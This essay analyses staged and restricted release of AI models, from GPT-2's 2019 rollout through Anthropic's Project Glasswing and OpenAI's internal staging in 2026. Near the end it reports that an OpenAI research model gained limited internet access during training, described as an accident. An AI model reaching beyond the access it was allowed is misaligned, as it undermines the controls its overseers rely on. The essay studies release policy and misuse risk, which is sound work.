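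OpenAI had a further motive when it released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. It quotes a senior member of OpenAI, under the name Cameron, who called the decision partly "a symbolic thing". OpenAI wanted researchers to get used to withholding models before they built one for which it really mattered. This kind of practice can succeed even if the model turns out to be harmless.

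### How much does silence prove?

OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone misused GPT-2 during its nine-month staged release. How much this should have reassured OpenAI depends on how long a first misuse usually takes to appear, and the known cases don't give a reliable median. Assumed numbers can still show how much the answer varies.

Suppose the median lag is 24 months and the chance of a first misuse is the same every month. If *m* is the median, the probability that nobody has misused the model after *t* months is

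2^(−*t*/*m*)

For nine months this is 77 per cent, so the wait has only a 23 per cent chance of revealing a first misuse.

Now suppose the developer starts with even odds that people will eventually misuse the model. If they never will, silence is certain. If they will, silence during the wait has some lower probability *s*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability of eventual misuse as

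*ps* / (*ps* + 1 − *p*)

where *p* is the original probability. With *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.77, the result is 44 per cent, so nine months of silence have lowered the probability by only six points. If there is only an even chance that anyone notices the first misuse, *s* rises to 0.89 and the result is 47 per cent.

The table gives the probability of eventual misuse after nine silent months, again starting from 50 per cent.

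| Median lag | Observers notice every first misuse | They notice half | They notice one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 44% | 47% | 49% |
| 3 months | 11% | 36% | 48% |
| 2 weeks | under 0.001% | 33% | 47% |

If the median lag between release and first misuse is two weeks and observers detect every case, nine months without a report practically rules out misuse. If observers miss nine cases in ten, the lack of reports is weak evidence even when the lag is short. The last two columns are probably too pessimistic because they cover only the first misuse. Later misuses give observers more chances to detect one, unless the same thing hides every case.

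Slow reporting also shortens the useful part of a wait. If every report took six months, about as long as the report on the spam program AkiraBot took, a nine-month wait would reveal misuse from only the first three months. With a median lag of 24 months, the probability would then fall only to 48 per cent.

To bring the probability down from 50 to 10 per cent, a developer has to wait until *s* falls to one-ninth, which takes about 3.2 times the median lag. That is a little over six weeks if the median is two weeks, but more than six years if it is 24 months, even with perfect detection.

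The chance of misuse is seldom constant, however. People were already waiting for a tool like Stable Diffusion, so the chance was highest in the first days, and a first week with no sign of misuse would have been stronger evidence than a ninth month with none. For GPT-2 the chance probably rose in May 2019, when a website let people with no technical skill use it. Suppose nobody can misuse a model until such a site opens six months after release, and the median lag after that is three months. Nine months with no sign of misuse since release would then lower the probability to 33 per cent, not to the 11 per cent in the table. An election can raise the chance for a few weeks, and a better rival model can reduce it to almost nothing.

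Another weakness of staging by size is that the developer watches a small model to learn about a large one. If the small model is too weak for spam, nobody will send spam with it, whether or not the large one would be dangerous. The absence of spam is then no evidence either way, and the probability that the large model is dangerous stays at 50 per cent however long the developer waits.

OpenAI learned more from testing GPT-2 than from watching for misuse. In August 2019 it reported that 72 per cent of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had selected the generated articles, as a propagandist would. OpenAI also found that fine-tuning made GPT-2's text harder to detect. Neither finding depended on anyone being harmed. OpenAI wrote that such findings made it more cautious about releasing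 language models, though it released a larger version of GPT-2 in the same announcement.

### Which steps can a developer reverse?

If a developer discovers misuse, its options depend on the kind of access it has given. The six levels of access in the table, and the examples, come from Solaiman.

| Level of access | Example | What the developer can see of outside use | Can it withdraw the model? |
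|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Google's Imagen | there is none | not needed |
| Staged | GPT-2 | depends on the step | depends on the step |
| Hosted on a website | Midjourney | prompts and results | yes |
| Programming interface | GPT-3 | requests from each account | yes |
| Downloadable weights | Meta's OPT-175B | very little | no |
| Fully open | GPT-J | very little | no |

Solaiman treats gating, the choice of who gets access, as a separate decision. Solaiman considers gating a useful barrier, even though users of a hosted model may share passwords or screens and researchers who know one another can pass on downloaded files.

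A staged release moves a model through the other levels. OpenAI published weights at every step, so if it had found evidence of misuse in June 2019, it could have withheld the next version of GPT-2 but not recalled the versions already out. Stability AI began with a hosted test of Stable Diffusion, which it could have shut down, but the weights leaked 12 days later. That left too little time for much research, since Solaiman estimates that substantial work on a system's social effects takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

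### The 2019 argument over GPT-2

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) the day after OpenAI announced the model. He estimated that training a copy in a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could do it with about $20,000 of equipment. He expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months, and he thought even that much warning was worth having.

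But Howard worried that a government planning a disinformation campaign could easily find $100,000, while many of the people who might build defences could not. Withholding GPT-2 would delay malicious use but leave fewer defences when it came. He wrote that he did not know which was worse.

In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Hugh Zhang argued against withholding the model. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. Unlike a bomb, a deception loses much of its force once people know it is possible. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that pictures could be altered. Photoshop did much less damage, Zhang argued, because everyone had heard of it. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

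Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). His main concern was astroturfing, in which an organisation fakes public support for its position. People had been able to spot fake comments sent to the US communications regulator about internet rules because the wording was almost identical. A language model could vary the wording of every comment at almost no cost. Readers who know that some comments are fake but can't tell which ones may stop trusting the genuine ones.

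Zelikman's argument seems stronger than Zhang's. AkiraBot later used a language model to vary its messages in just this way, though for advertising rather than politics. Zhang's argument is weaker still for sexual images, which can humiliate the person shown even when every viewer knows they are fake.

The two agreed on more than their titles suggest. Zelikman expected someone to copy GPT-2 within a few months, and conceded that large companies and governments could build their own version. He wanted OpenAI to lend the model to non-profit researchers under contract, and said he would probably have supported a fixed delay if he had believed lawmakers would use the time.

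### How others copied GPT-2

The predictions that GPT-2 would be copied quickly were right. Shevlane estimates that it took about four to seven months before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2, and calls the staged release a partial success.

The first serious challenge was Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built to write fake news. They published smaller versions in late May 2019 and sent the largest to researchers who asked for it by email. Rowan Zellers, who led the project, checked applicants by searching for their names on Google.

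In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied the largest GPT-2 and planned to publish it. The work had taken him about 200 hours and $43,000 worth of computing, which Google provided for free. Clark, then at OpenAI, called him to explain the risks in more detail, but Leahy was still inclined to publish. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of very advanced AI, then persuaded him to keep the model private. The researcher argued that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that laboratories needed to get into the habit of caution before they built something worse. Leahy's model also turned out to be much weaker than the original.

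Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish their copy of GPT-2, on 22 August. They had used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, mostly on versions that turned out no better than their first. Gokaslan thought a patient person could make a copy for less than $10,000. Salesforce published CTRL the following month. OpenAI could still learn from watching GPT-2 after that, but anyone could now get a model comparable to the largest version, which OpenAI was still withholding. Cameron told Shevlane that the existence of such models contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the largest version in November.

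Other groups did hold back. The start-up AI21 Labs thought OpenAI exaggerated the danger but followed its schedule out of respect. Hugging Face also waited. NVIDIA published the code for an even larger model but withheld the weights, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad publicity. Shevlane argues that such restraint is easier for companies than for universities, because companies review their employees' papers and can block publication.

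A copied model becomes public if just one group publishes it, even if most groups hold back. If ten groups can copy a model and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Google's cloud business made publication more likely by giving away computing. Gokaslan believed Google wanted researchers to publish work done on its processors, which competed with NVIDIA's.

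Clark later suspected that withholding GPT-2 had encouraged people to copy it, partly to prove OpenAI wrong. Leahy's account supports this. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had made GPT-2 into "a myth", and that making something off limits made it more enticing. Zellers and the Brown students said, more practically, that they wanted to study GPT-2 and couldn't get adequate access. OpenAI had offered Zellers's group a demonstration of a smaller version, without the weights. Giving more researchers proper access might have removed that motive without putting the model online, although each additional copy would have made a leak more likely.

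Even if Clark is right, the number of copies is a poor measure of whether the delay worked, because an open release in February would have given everyone the full model six months before the Brown students did. Any harm from provoking people into copying the model is more likely to come later, when more of them know how to build the next one.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument for early openness in an October 2022 email to the company's board. Willison (2026), a programmer, quoted the email on his blog after it came out in a lawsuit. Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, because this "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models". He added that it would make it harder for new competitors to raise money, so safety was evidently not the only consideration. The deterrent effect can't be very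 strong, since Stable Diffusion's open release did not stop other companies from publishing image generators.

Falling training costs limit what any delay can achieve. Clark estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024, after doubling both figures to be cautious. If the fall was steady, the cost halved about every eight months. At that rate, training the model at the end of OpenAI's nine-month wait would have cost less than half as much as at the beginning.

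### When does extra time help defenders?

Gokaslan defended publication by comparing GPT-2 with a software flaw, which researchers often disclose about a month after warning the software's maker. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why the comparison may fail. Publication helps attackers most if they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Releasing trained weights adds people who could not have paid for the training to this group. Whether publication also helps defenders depends on whether a remedy exists and how easily they can spread it.

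Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks, and automatic updates then deliver the repair to every user. Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Voice cloning exploits people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which a software update can't change.

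Automatic detection only partly solves the problem. Zellers's team found that the Grover articles that got past a detector were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many of them. Detecting cloned voices on the telephone might require monitoring ordinary calls.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will often aid misuse more than it helps prevent it, and that this is true more often for AI research than for software flaws. By their reasoning, the value of a delay depends on the misuse. Two months may be enough to fix a web browser, but a year does little to protect someone from a fake nude picture.

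They also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish anyway. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a reasonable test for an individual, but a developer planning a staged release still has to expect some people to ignore it.

### Hosted first, open later

A developer can host a model for some months before publishing its weights. Meanwhile, it can count the requests its safeguards block, which gives it evidence of demand for misuse before anyone has succeeded in causing harm.

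This plan's weakness is that the safeguards disappear when the developer releases the weights. If nobody misuses a well-guarded hosted model, the developer has learned mainly that the safeguards work. DALL-E 2's good record would have been a poor forecast of what people would do with its weights. Without waiting for a first misuse, the developer can get a better forecast by switching off the safeguards in private, fine-tuning the model as an abuser might, and testing the result.

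Rivals' open models also limit how much harm a hosted stage can postpone. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best open model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. The research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

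If the median lag is 24 months and the chance of a first misuse is the same each month, a three-month wait has an 8 per cent chance of including a first misuse, and a seven-month wait has an 18 per cent chance. If the median is two weeks, a three-month wait has a 99 per cent chance. A leading developer has time to learn about misuses that appear quickly, such as sexual images, but probably not about slow ones. A developer whose model is no better than the open models already available does not have this head start, though its waiting would also postpone less harm.

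### Restricted access in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

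Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Its reviewers and outside security firms checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated serious and found that 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated.

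The main lesson was that people could not repair flaws as fast as the model found them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14 per cent. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The update gives an average repair time of two weeks, but this presumably covers only the flaws already repaired. If so, the true average is longer, for the same reason that a list of only misused models makes the lag before misuse look too short.

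The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the small number of repairs suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Anthropic's explanation for the low number is plausible, since many reports were recent and maintainers were overworked. Anthropic also had a good reason not to describe flaws that attackers could still use. As evidence of Mythos's ability, the update cites Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. That was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that Mythos is better than Anthropic's earlier model, but not that it is better than competitors' models.

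On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the company expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. Seven days later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5's safeguards prevented ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Vetted users got Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

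The restricted stage had lasted 63 days. Software companies usually get up to 90 days to repair a flaw before its discoverer publishes it, so those 90 days had not run out for any flaw reported after the project began. Anthropic evidently relied on the safeguards to protect software that nobody had repaired yet. It may have finished the safeguards in that last week, or it may have accepted more risk than its statement of 2 June implied.

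The restricted stage helped find flaws and showed how slowly people repair them. It could reveal very little about whether criminals would misuse the model, because Anthropic had chosen organisations, such as Apple and Microsoft, with strong reasons not to attack anyone. By October, Anthropic had divided its programme for security professionals into three levels of access. This wider access should provide better evidence about misuse, since the company has to trust more people whom it knows less well.

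OpenAI also staged access inside the company. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release, and it has cut off live internet access during the training of its most advanced models. The incident was an accident rather than misuse, but OpenAI learned of a serious weakness before any customer had the model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing these precautions require during development at 20 per cent and predicted that customers would wait longer for new agents.

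Developers also use each model as evidence about the next. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists direct tests, experience with released models, and monitoring after release among the sources for its risk assessments. But as with the small versions of GPT-2, finding no misuse of an earlier model is no evidence that people won't misuse an ability that only the new model has.
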